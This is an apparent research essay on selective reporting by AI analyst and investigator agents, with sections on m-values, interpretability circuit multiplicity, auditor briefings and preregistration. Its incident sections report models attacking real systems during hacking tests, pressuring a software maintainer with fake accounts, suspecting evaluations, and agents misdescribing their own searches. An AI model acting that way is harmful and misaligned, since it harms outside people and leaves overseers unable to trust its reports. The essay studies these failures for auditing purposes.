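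The logs show how the agents' analyses diverged through steps that were each normal statistical reasoning. A pro-immigration agent and an anti-immigration agent ran nearly the same simple regression and got nearly the same negative result. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by yearly flows of migrants, which tended to give positive results, than by the number of migrants already in the country, which tended to give negative ones.

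Reading all 100 analyses in a run log doesn't fully undo the bias, because the later analyses have already drifted towards the agent's belief. The full log would be enough if the agents had explored evenly and been selective only in choosing among the results. To see how far the analyses drifted, a reader also needs logs from agents that started with other beliefs.

These results seem to conflict with Bertran and colleagues' finding that belief alone matters little. One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues required each agent to produce 100 results and pick one, and reminded it of its perspective in every round. A belief can't affect an analysis much until the agent has results to react to, which fits the absence of a gap in the first round. The difference is probably not due to Bertran and colleagues' use of a fixed quantity, because Miao and colleagues fixed theirs in a further test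 and still found similar gaps. How much the reminders contributed is unknown, because neither team tested their effect.

### What reviewers can see

Of the 160 analyses the agents chose to report, 137 (86%) passed the AI review, with about the same pass rate on both sides. The gaps above come only from those 137. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two reviewers passed the analysis.

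The reviewers received a summary of the chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives, but did not see the other 99 analyses. They judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question, and for most of these reports they decided that one could. Even a careful reviewer can't detect selection from such a summary, because nothing in it depends on how many alternatives the agent tried.

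The 86% pass rate is for analyses that another agent had already checked and, where needed, repaired. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), but two reviewers who each pass most analyses would agree on about two thirds by chance. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. High pass rates are therefore stronger evidence that these reports get through review than that the analyses are sound.

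Limited evidence from medicine suggests that AI agents may generate and approve a wider range of conclusions than a careful expert would find defensible. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents reanalysed published papers, and a language model scored how much each alternative analysis changed the paper's conclusion. A medical expert then examined ten high-scoring alternatives. Two suggested an important change, but the expert thought they were probably less defensible than the original choices. Seven only qualified the conclusion slightly, and one remained unresolved.

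Even so, the search is cheap. Each run in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so generating twenty reports to choose from would cost about $34.

### Comparing a report with the analyses that nobody reported

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have reported. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines other analyses. Let t₀ be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a distribution Π of analyses that pass review. Then

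m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }.

The formula for m takes the share of analyses with results at or beyond the reported one, in whichever direction is rarer, and doubles it because a result can be extreme in either direction. Suppose the regulator reports that the shopping assistant chooses Brennick 14 percentage points more often than its rivals. If 12 out of 1,000 defensible analyses of the same conversations give a gap of at least 14 points, then m is 2 × 0.012, or 0.024. The reported gap may still be correct, but most other defensible analyses would have given a smaller one.

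People rarely record the analyses they abandon, so Π used to be hard to estimate. The logs of AI analysts do record them, and Miao and colleagues use these logs to estimate Π in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of a neutral researcher, and a set of independent agents receives each description. Every analysis the agents try goes through the same review, including those they would never have reported, and the analyses that pass form the reference distribution. For the immigration question, 60 runs cost about $100 in total and produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. About 71% of those that passed gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty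 than the sampling of respondents did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams' reports were random draws from the reference distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

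This is consistent with substantial selective reporting, as Miao and colleagues say, but people may also work differently from the agents. An m-value compares a report with what the agents tried, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never fitted. A team could therefore get an extreme m-value because it searched for a striking result or because it used a better method than the agents did.

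Miao and colleagues state that the m-value also varies with the agents, beliefs and prompts used to build Π, and that repeating the procedure may not give the same number. The range of choices also came partly from the researchers, who told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice, as *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt Π with a different agent based on GPT-5.4, the human reports kept nearly the same order by m-value (a correlation of 0.93), and 93% stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. However, most reports were far from that threshold, and calling every report unremarkable would have matched the original classification 86.5% of the time.

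In a dispute, each party could also be selective in choosing the reference distribution Π. A developer could fill it with agents that doubt the accusation, which would make the regulator's result look extreme. A typical result can also be false. If most of the agents make the same mistake, the one analysis that avoids it will have the lowest m-value.

### Data with nothing to find

No one knows the right answer for real survey data, so the spread between agents reveals little about how often they are wrong. Simulated data solve this problem as control models do. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated share returns and eight variables that might predict them. An agent could look for a forecasting model and report that it would beat a simple average of past returns, or conclude that no model would.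 In 110 of the samples, none of the variables was related to returns.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional statistical test that corrects for the number of variables tried. The table also includes the results after Liu added one sentence telling the agent to claim success only if it could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, accounting for every model it had tried. "Detections" are positive reports on 80 samples that contained a weak real signal.

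| | False alarms | Detections | False alarms with the 5% rule | Detections with the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | | |

Opus and Terra detected more real signals than the conventional test but raised many more false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a positive report was 2.2 for Opus, 3.6 for Sol, 1.9 for Terra and 1.3 for Qwen, compared with 7 for the test. When Liu loosened the test until it raised as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial agents clearly outperformed it, and Qwen did worse. The comparison favours the test somewhat, because the simulated data had at most one simple signal, so the agents had little chance to benefit from more inventive models.

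The 5% rule raised the value of a positive report from Opus to about 16, although this figure is based on only three false alarms. With the rule, Sol and Terra lost most of their detections. The rule left each agent to decide how to allow for its own search, so it made some agents far more cautious than others. Anyone who adds such a rule to an investigator agent's instructions would have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates again.

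Telling the agents what to expect raised or lowered how often they reported success. On 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, Liu told them that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, that forecasting was very unlikely to work, or neither. Opus reported success on 61% of samples after the optimistic sentence, 32% after the pessimistic one and 46% with neither. The corresponding figures were 59%, 19% and 38% for Sol, and 87%, 34% and 68% for Terra. The optimistic sentence also increased the number of false alarms.

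An agent can rationally require less evidence for a claim that earlier research supports, but the reader of its report may then count that research again. Suppose the regulator's instructions mention a hundred customer complaints about Brennick, and the agent, influenced by the complaints, reports favouritism. If the court then hears the complaints as separate evidence alongside the report, it counts them twice. To avoid this, the reader has to see the agent's instructions. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose exact prompts along with their code and data.

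Liu also ran the agents three times on each of 40 samples. On the 20 samples without a signal, Opus reached the same conclusion in all three runs 80% of the time, Sol 85% and Terra 70%. On those with a signal, the shares were 85%, 70% and 70%. For these three models, two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. Qwen was much less stable. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the samples without a signal and 15% of those with one.

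That agreement among the commercial agents offers limited reassurance because runs on the same sample are correlated. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 26% of the variation in Opus's decisions, 41% in Sol's and 46% in Terra's. The rest came from differences between samples, which implies correlations between runs of about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54. By the formula for effective sample size, ten runs on one sample are equivalent to 1.3 to 1.7 independent runs. False alarms often arise because the data happen to contain a misleading pattern, which the next run also finds, so rerunning Opus to check a false claim would usually confirm it.

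Agents raise false alarms much more often when someone asks them for a finding. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. An analyst who ran independent tests at the 5% level and reported the most significant result would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and 41 to reach 88%. On Liu's samples, where the agents were free to report nothing, Opus 5.5 raised false alarms on 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 16%. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to worry about investigator agents that are told the target has a hidden flaw.

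Gunsilius and colleagues also offer a correction that uses the agent's own behaviour instead of a reference distribution. After the agent finishes, they reset it and give it many random subsamples of the data. They run the code from its original analysis on each subsample and note where the result looks at least as favourable as the one it reported. They then divide how often the agent chooses that analysis on the favourable subsamples by how often it chooses it overall. This ratio, λ, is 1 if the agent ignores the results when it chooses. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. For example, a reported p-value of 0.03 with a λ of 2.4 becomes about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

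In their simulations, this reduced the false alarm rate to nearly 5%. The agents' own corrections for multiple tests did not achieve this, because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data. Agents' descriptions of their own searches were also unreliable, since some agents selected strongly while stating that they had not. The method assumes that a person wrote the instructions before seeing any results and did not change them afterward, so it can't correct for a regulator who rewrites the prompt after each disappointing run.

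### What carries over to interpretability

The list of forking paths in the Brennick case suggests that an interpretability investigation offers at least as many defensible choices as a survey analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for the common task of finding a circuit, the set of internal connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. The study used ordinary software instead of agents, and examined how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentence described earlier.

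Mahale preregistered a grid of seven kinds of choice, such as how to disable a connection, how to score the result, and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file with a regulator about which layers of the model contributed most and whether many or few components took part. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement.

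Two randomly chosen combinations of settings produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of combinations, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers. The next most common, produced by 28%, attributed it to late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Changing the random seed, which only selected the example sentences, had almost no effect. An analyst who reran one combination with new seeds would therefore see stable results, but another analyst using different settings could get equally stable results that contradicted them.

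Part of the 73.2% comes from disagreement about circuit size, which is partly a matter of how much detail an analyst wants. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered. This is the safer figure to quote. The study covers only one small model and one task. More than half of the combinations gave no circuit at all, and one scoring method supplied about half of the rest. The grid gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts would favour some settings.

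Contradictory explanations can also each look sound when read alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit can have more than one valid interpretation. A regulator and a developer could each submit a different circuit with a perfect score. A reviewer who received only one of them, with its score and method, would have no more reason to reject it than Miao and colleagues' reviewers had to reject most of the immigration reports.

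Reruns also take few resources in both fields. Interpretability therefore meets all three conditions that made selective reporting easy in the data-analysis experiments.

### What new data can fix

The largest difference is that a regulator can check a finding by putting new questions to the target, while survey analysts cannot go back to 1996 and interview more people. All 40 agents on the immigration question had to use the same survey answers, so a misleading pattern in those answers could affect every run. Testing on new data would remove most of the repeated false alarms in Liu's experiment. When Liu applied a fixed test to months of returns that the agents had not seen, it gave false alarms at most 5% of the time. It detected the weak signal for only 25% to 28% of the samples, partly because it had just 360 more months to work with, whereas a regulator can ask for as many answers as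 it can pay for.

If an explanation predicts how the target will respond to an edited prompt, researchers can check it by running that prompt, the same kind of test as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. The pro- and anti-immigration agents could not settle their dispute this way, because nobody could raise immigration in one country and observe the effect.

However, a disadvantage of generating data is that two investigator agents may collect different data from the same target because each writes its own questions, whereas two analysts of one survey share their data. For example, Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote a new sentence about two people in a park to test whether a component responded only to sentences about giving. Such tests are a good way to refine a hypothesis, but an agent trying to confirm or dismiss a suspicion can also choose what to ask, a kind of exploration that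 Miao and colleagues' agents did not have.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit tools of the trade* that an auditor's briefing can strongly affect what it elicits. They used the automated auditor Petri to test models doing programming work for behaviours including reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They ran about 20 audits with each kind of background material for each combination of auditor and target, and other language models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

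The researchers did not ask these auditors to favour either conclusion. When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When it could read an unrelated codebase instead, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In a later test, the benchmark's short abstract alone produced most of the increase. The increase vanished when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tried.

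New data therefore protect against selective reporting only if the final questions don't come from the agent that made the claim, or if someone fixes the rule for writing them before seeing any answers. If either condition is met, a behavioural claim such as "the target chooses Brennick in 60% of matched pairs" is much safer from selection than anything in the immigration study. New data help less with a claim about mechanism. If several circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, more examples of the behaviour can't show which circuit is right, and Mahale's results suggest that the choice of method will often decide which one an analyst reports. Intervening on the components can exclude some explanations, but the intervention method was also one of the choices in Mahale's grid.

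### Opposing briefs for interpretability agents

No published study appears to have given interpretability agents opposing briefs, for example by telling one that the shopping assistant favours Brennick and another that the accusation is baseless. Slater and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it varied background material rather than beliefs, and its auditors only talked to their targets. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions told every agent that the target had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show what difference this one-sided brief made.

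Another experiment suggests that a brief could strongly affect the verdict on a model with no hidden quirk. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a conversation with a model and either described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. For a version of Llama-70B not trained to have a quirk, the auditor concluded that there was none only 49% of the time under one set of instructions to the model and 53% under another. When the instructions forbade models to deny having goals, the auditor rarely reached that conclusion about a model without a quirk. The instructions influenced the verdict even though they were given to the model being audited and the auditor could read them. The false descriptions were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model.

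The missing experiment would be easy to set up with existing methods. Researchers would plant a brand preference in some target models and leave others as controls, then give half of the agents a brief that asserts the preference and half a brief that denies it. The difference in false-alarm rates on the control models would correspond to the gap that Miao and colleagues found on scrambled data. The difference in detection rates would show how many more real preferences agents miss when the brief denies them. Researchers could use the run logs to check whether a brief changes the questions an agent asks or only the hypothesis it reports. They could then measure how much of the disagreement remains under a behavioural test that uses the same new questions for every agent. Until someone runs this experiment, a court cannot know how much a regulator's or a developer's wording can shift an interpretability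 agent's report, and the data-analysis results give it good reason not to assume that the shift is small.

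## What published records show about registration and disclosure

For now, a court has to judge an interpretability agent's report by what its authors disclose about their runs. Developers and government testers disclose a good deal about their investigations of AI models, but they choose what to include. Medicine and psychology went further and asked researchers to register a plan before seeing any results. Researchers in both fields have since studied whether registration helped.

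### Disclosure in AI investigations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The test environment had internet access, and in one run the model sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Readers need both numbers because the worst transcript alone doesn't show how often the model took such actions.

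Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated the incident for AISI by replaying it in a simulation. They took the notes the model had used to continue its work, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model carry on while an agent based on Claude Opus 5 simulated the results of its tool calls. In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. That assessment also used replays, along with interpretability tools. The table compares these two investigations with the *AuditBench* experiments.

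| | Järviniemi and colleagues | Anthropic, September | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 225 replays of the incident per model; 200 to 500 runs per model in a wider test | Seven original runs; counts for some follow-up experiments, percentages for others | 896 per set of tools |
| Prompts | Task instructions and edited notes, with redactions | Some questions and edits quoted, others described | The agent's instructions |
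| Runs left out | One model missing from the main incident figures, with the reason; its results are in an appendix | A set of transcripts that the first search missed | A training mistake, followed by retraining and reruns |
| Controls | Other models; notes with more or fewer added facts | Replays with real, fake and unedited evidence; matched text for one interpretability measure | No unmodified model |
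| Pooling rule | A replay counts as an attack if the model completes, attempts or prepares one | One kind of signal counts if it appears in three of five readings | A run succeeds if one of up to ten predictions matches |
| Access to logs | Unredacted for a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic; shared with an outside investigator | One transcript public; wide access for an outside investigator | Agent, models and test code public |

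Exact counts let a reader judge how firm a result is. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays when its notes had 16 added facts, and in 3 of 25 when the notes also had a section telling it not to attack. The second result is compatible with a long-run rate from 3% to 31%. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. The assessment doesn't give the number of replays with these percentages, so readers have to guess it. Both are multiples of five, which would fit 20 replays each.

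Järviniemi and colleagues also disclosed that their result depended on which question they chose to ask the models. When they asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said it would. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. A team that published just one of the two questions could have truthfully reported either number.

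The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main incident figures because it so often suspected a simulation. The appendix includes its results, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can add them back. The team also labels many of its quotations from the models' reasoning "cherry-picked for clarity", and says it picked them from a few random examples flagged by a classifier. Those quotations can illustrate a kind of reasoning, but the label means they shouldn't be taken as typical.

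Some of the details reveal weaknesses. Opus 5 was one of the models under test, but it also ran the simulation and classified every model's output, including its own. The team also read models' answers to compile a list of 15 invalid arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, then counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most often. If much of the list came from Mythos 5's answers, the method would favour this result, because the list would lack bad arguments that only other models make. Compiling the list from equal numbers of answers by each model, and then counting the arguments in new answers, would remove this doubt.

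Controls matter even more for the interpretability results. One of Anthropic's tools measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The assessment treats this difference as only a weak hint of unspoken doubt, though the 11.6% figure alone might look like good evidence.

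Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in a paragraph of text, which sometimes contains invented details. The team applied it to an internal research model that had broken into outside systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model answered no 225 times out of 300, but continued the task anyway in 210 of those cases. In 10 of the 210, at least three of the tool's five readings mentioned rationalising. The team found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 answers, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal (0.952^15 = 0.48) even if the signal were equally common in both groups. A reader also can't tell from the three-in-five rule when the team chose it, or what a two-in-five rule would have shown.

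Preparing logs for an outsider can expose omissions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Staff were later collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to investigate independently, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident. A larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

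Anthropic also corrected its earlier interpretation of the three incidents. In July it had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which is what the models had written in their reasoning. Less than three months later, after the replays and further analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

A run count covers only the experiments included in the report. Checking whether the published experiment was the planned one requires a record dated before the first run, which a registry provides.

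### Heart trials before and after registration

In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers enter a trial's design and its primary outcome, the main measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large heart trials from before and after the register opened. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all 55 trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements and were published between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published later were registered, and only 2 of them (8%) found such a benefit.

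One explanation is that researchers in the earlier trials could choose the primary outcome after seeing the results. The later trials give this some support, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have made that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier share. Kaplan and Irvin also checked two other explanations, but the proportion of placebo-controlled trials had not changed, and industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit.

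Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. Trials weren't assigned to registration at random, and other things changed over the same period. Patients in later trials were already taking better drugs, such as statins, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Journals had also adopted stricter reporting rules in the late 1990s. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance, so no statistical adjustment of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from the other changes. Trials published soon after 2000 had also begun before the register opened, so their entries can't guarantee that the plans hadn't already been altered.

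*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo et al., 2017) avoided the problem of change over time by comparing trials that a medical database indexed in a single month. It found little difference in positive findings between registered and unregistered trials. Registration could still have an effect that this comparison missed, because researchers who register may differ from those who don't, and only published trials were included. But the result is a reason not to attribute the whole fall from 57% to 8% to registration.

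### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Comparing publications with a complete record gives the best evidence that selective reporting happens, though not that registration cures it. Companies that want to sell a drug in the US have to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans and results, including results they would rather not publish. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

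| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 were published in journals, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 to be positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

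The table also gives a likelihood ratio of the kind a court could use for an agent's report. A trial that the FDA judged positive had a 97% chance of being published as positive, and any other trial had a 31% chance, so a positive publication only about tripled the odds that the FDA had judged the trial positive. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but the effect on a reader is the same.

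This selection happened even though a regulator held the plans and the results. Few doctors or journal editors compared those records with the publications, and a register does little to prevent selective reporting if nobody makes that comparison. When Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, the gap between effect sizes in the journals and in the FDA's records was 0.05 standard deviations, half as large as before. That is encouraging, though it is another before-and-after comparison.

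*COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked whether registration alone keeps researchers to their plans. It compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with the trial's protocol or register entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report planned outcomes and explain any changes. On average, the 67 trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes each, and every addition created another chance of a false finding.

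The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that the project ignored later amendments and treated early register entries as the standard, even though these were often vague or out of date. The objection is fair for some of the verdicts, since researchers can change an outcome for legitimate reasons. But it also implies that readers can't rely on many register entries to show what a trial planned to measure.

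Preregistrations in psychology can also be vague. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker et al., 2020) compared 53 preregistrations written on a detailed form with 53 written with little guidance. The detailed form left researchers less freedom to choose their analyses later, but neither format removed it all. Coders agreed on the number of hypotheses in a preregistration only 14% of the time. An entry would be just as vague if it recorded only that an agent will test whether a shopping assistant "favours Brennick".

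Researchers also depart from clear plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned sample size, the rules for excluding data, or the statistical analysis. For an investigator agent, these correspond to the number of runs, the rules for discarding runs, and the pooling rule. Deviating can be the right decision, such as when a tool breaks midway, but the badge misleads readers if the report omits the deviation.

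### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the question, methods and analysis before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. This addresses switched outcomes, and also unpublished results, because the journal can't reject the paper for finding nothing.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They looked at the first hypothesis in each paper, which was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Without selection, a 96% success rate would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to be large enough to detect it, which few psychologists would claim for their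 field.

The difference still doesn't measure the format's effect, because authors choose which format to use. They may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, since the format guarantees publication even if the idea fails. Many of the Registered Reports were also replications. Their hypotheses were supported 39% of the time, compared with 50% for the Registered Reports that weren't replications, so replications account for only a small part of the gap. The authors' doubts could account for more. A fair test would assign similar studies to the two formats at random.

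The format's appeal is that a reader who sees a positive result knows that a negative one would also have been published. A low success rate is not a merit in itself, since a laboratory could reach 44% by testing bad ideas or running poor experiments. In a dispute over the shopping assistant, an outsider could take the journal's role by approving the prompts, control models and decision rule, and publishing the outcome whichever side it helped.

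### Room for exploration

Some researchers think registration discourages discovery. The neuroscientist Sophie Scott (2013), in *Pre-registration would put science in chains*, argued that much valuable research is exploratory and doesn't fit a plan fixed in advance. This objection is especially strong for investigator agents, since much of their appeal is that they can find the unexpected.

Registration doesn't have to cover exploration. *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (Wagenmakers et al., 2012) proposed that researchers explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and then test them on new data under a fixed plan. Under this approach, the regulator in the Brennick case would let the agent follow any lead, and would then register the claim, the questions, the number of runs and the threshold before starting fresh runs.

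In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the team replayed the end of the run for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed down in only 5.5% of replays, and never when the team replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The real name did have an effect, but a much smaller one than someone might reasonably infer from the original transcript alone.

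The same replays show why someone should set details such as the cut-off beforehand. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, independent of the other sets, it would stop within a hundred actions 43% of the time. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If a developer and a regulator could each choose the cut-off after seeing the replays, the developer could describe the model as likely to stop and the regulator could describe it as almost certain to continue.

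New runs can't always recreate the original conditions. AISI could not let Mythos 5 attack the maintainer again, so Järviniemi and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. In their wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently had it believed they were real. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also more often suspected an alignment test, so the team could not say how much of the improvement was real. A finding that depends on a live system may therefore have to remain exploratory.

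A party could also run the confirmation in private, repeat it if it fails, and register only the attempt that succeeds. This is difficult with a heart trial, which needs hospitals and patients, but easy with an agent. A register of agents' runs therefore needs a way to show that there were no earlier attempts.

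## Logging and preregistration methods built for AI agents

Preregistration protects a medical trial because the data don't exist when the researchers write the plan. In an interpretability investigation, the target model already exists, so the regulator's staff could run the agent forty times in private and register only the prompts and settings that produced a positive result. The plan would still be dated before the official run, and outsiders couldn't tell that the staff had already seen results from the same setup.

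Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much a finding can change with the experimental settings. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could therefore select three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the result is robust.

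Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favorable result, which increases the need to commit to a plan in advance. The objection still holds for preregistration that only timestamps a plan, since at these prices it restrains only researchers who were already honest. Vaccaro's template therefore asks for the pilot history: how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. She acknowledges that researchers can lie about this, but a false statement on a dated record is riskier for them than leaving the history out, especially if the record may be used in court.

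Published code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't include the earlier versions, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a method for studies in which a language model labels or measures data. The method guards against p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result, by running the final analysis on a model that nobody can try in advance.

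1. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models.
2. The researcher registers them, along with the statistical test, the treatment of invalid answers, and a rule for which future models are eligible. An outsider must be able to apply this rule to any new release.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

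The team tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, and the team assumed that none was. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about 50% of the pairs. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted how often a combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. The last row below comes from counting all the valid results in the paper's tables.

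| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a false effect | At least 3% "AI" | At least 53% "second day" |
| False effects with a later model to test | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| False effects among all valid results | 12% | 24% |

On the food diaries, a false effect carried over 27% of the time, compared with 24% for any combination on any model. Searching the old model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage. On the peer reviews, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the advantage remained. The method moves the error rate back towards what it would be without a search, which can still be high if the threshold is lenient. Only two of the 44 false effects on the food diaries reached 59%, the level needed for significance at 5% in a one-sided test on 100 pairs.

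Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and one of them did so again on Grok 4.20. The other six failed to, but with only seven cases, the long-run rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

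Someone might try to get a false effect past the method by registering the combination with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of these choices still failed. Within any one company's models, at least half failed, though some of those samples were small. The method could also still find real effects. After the team built a true difference into the food diaries, testing the next model confirmed it about as often as retesting the same model on resampled data.

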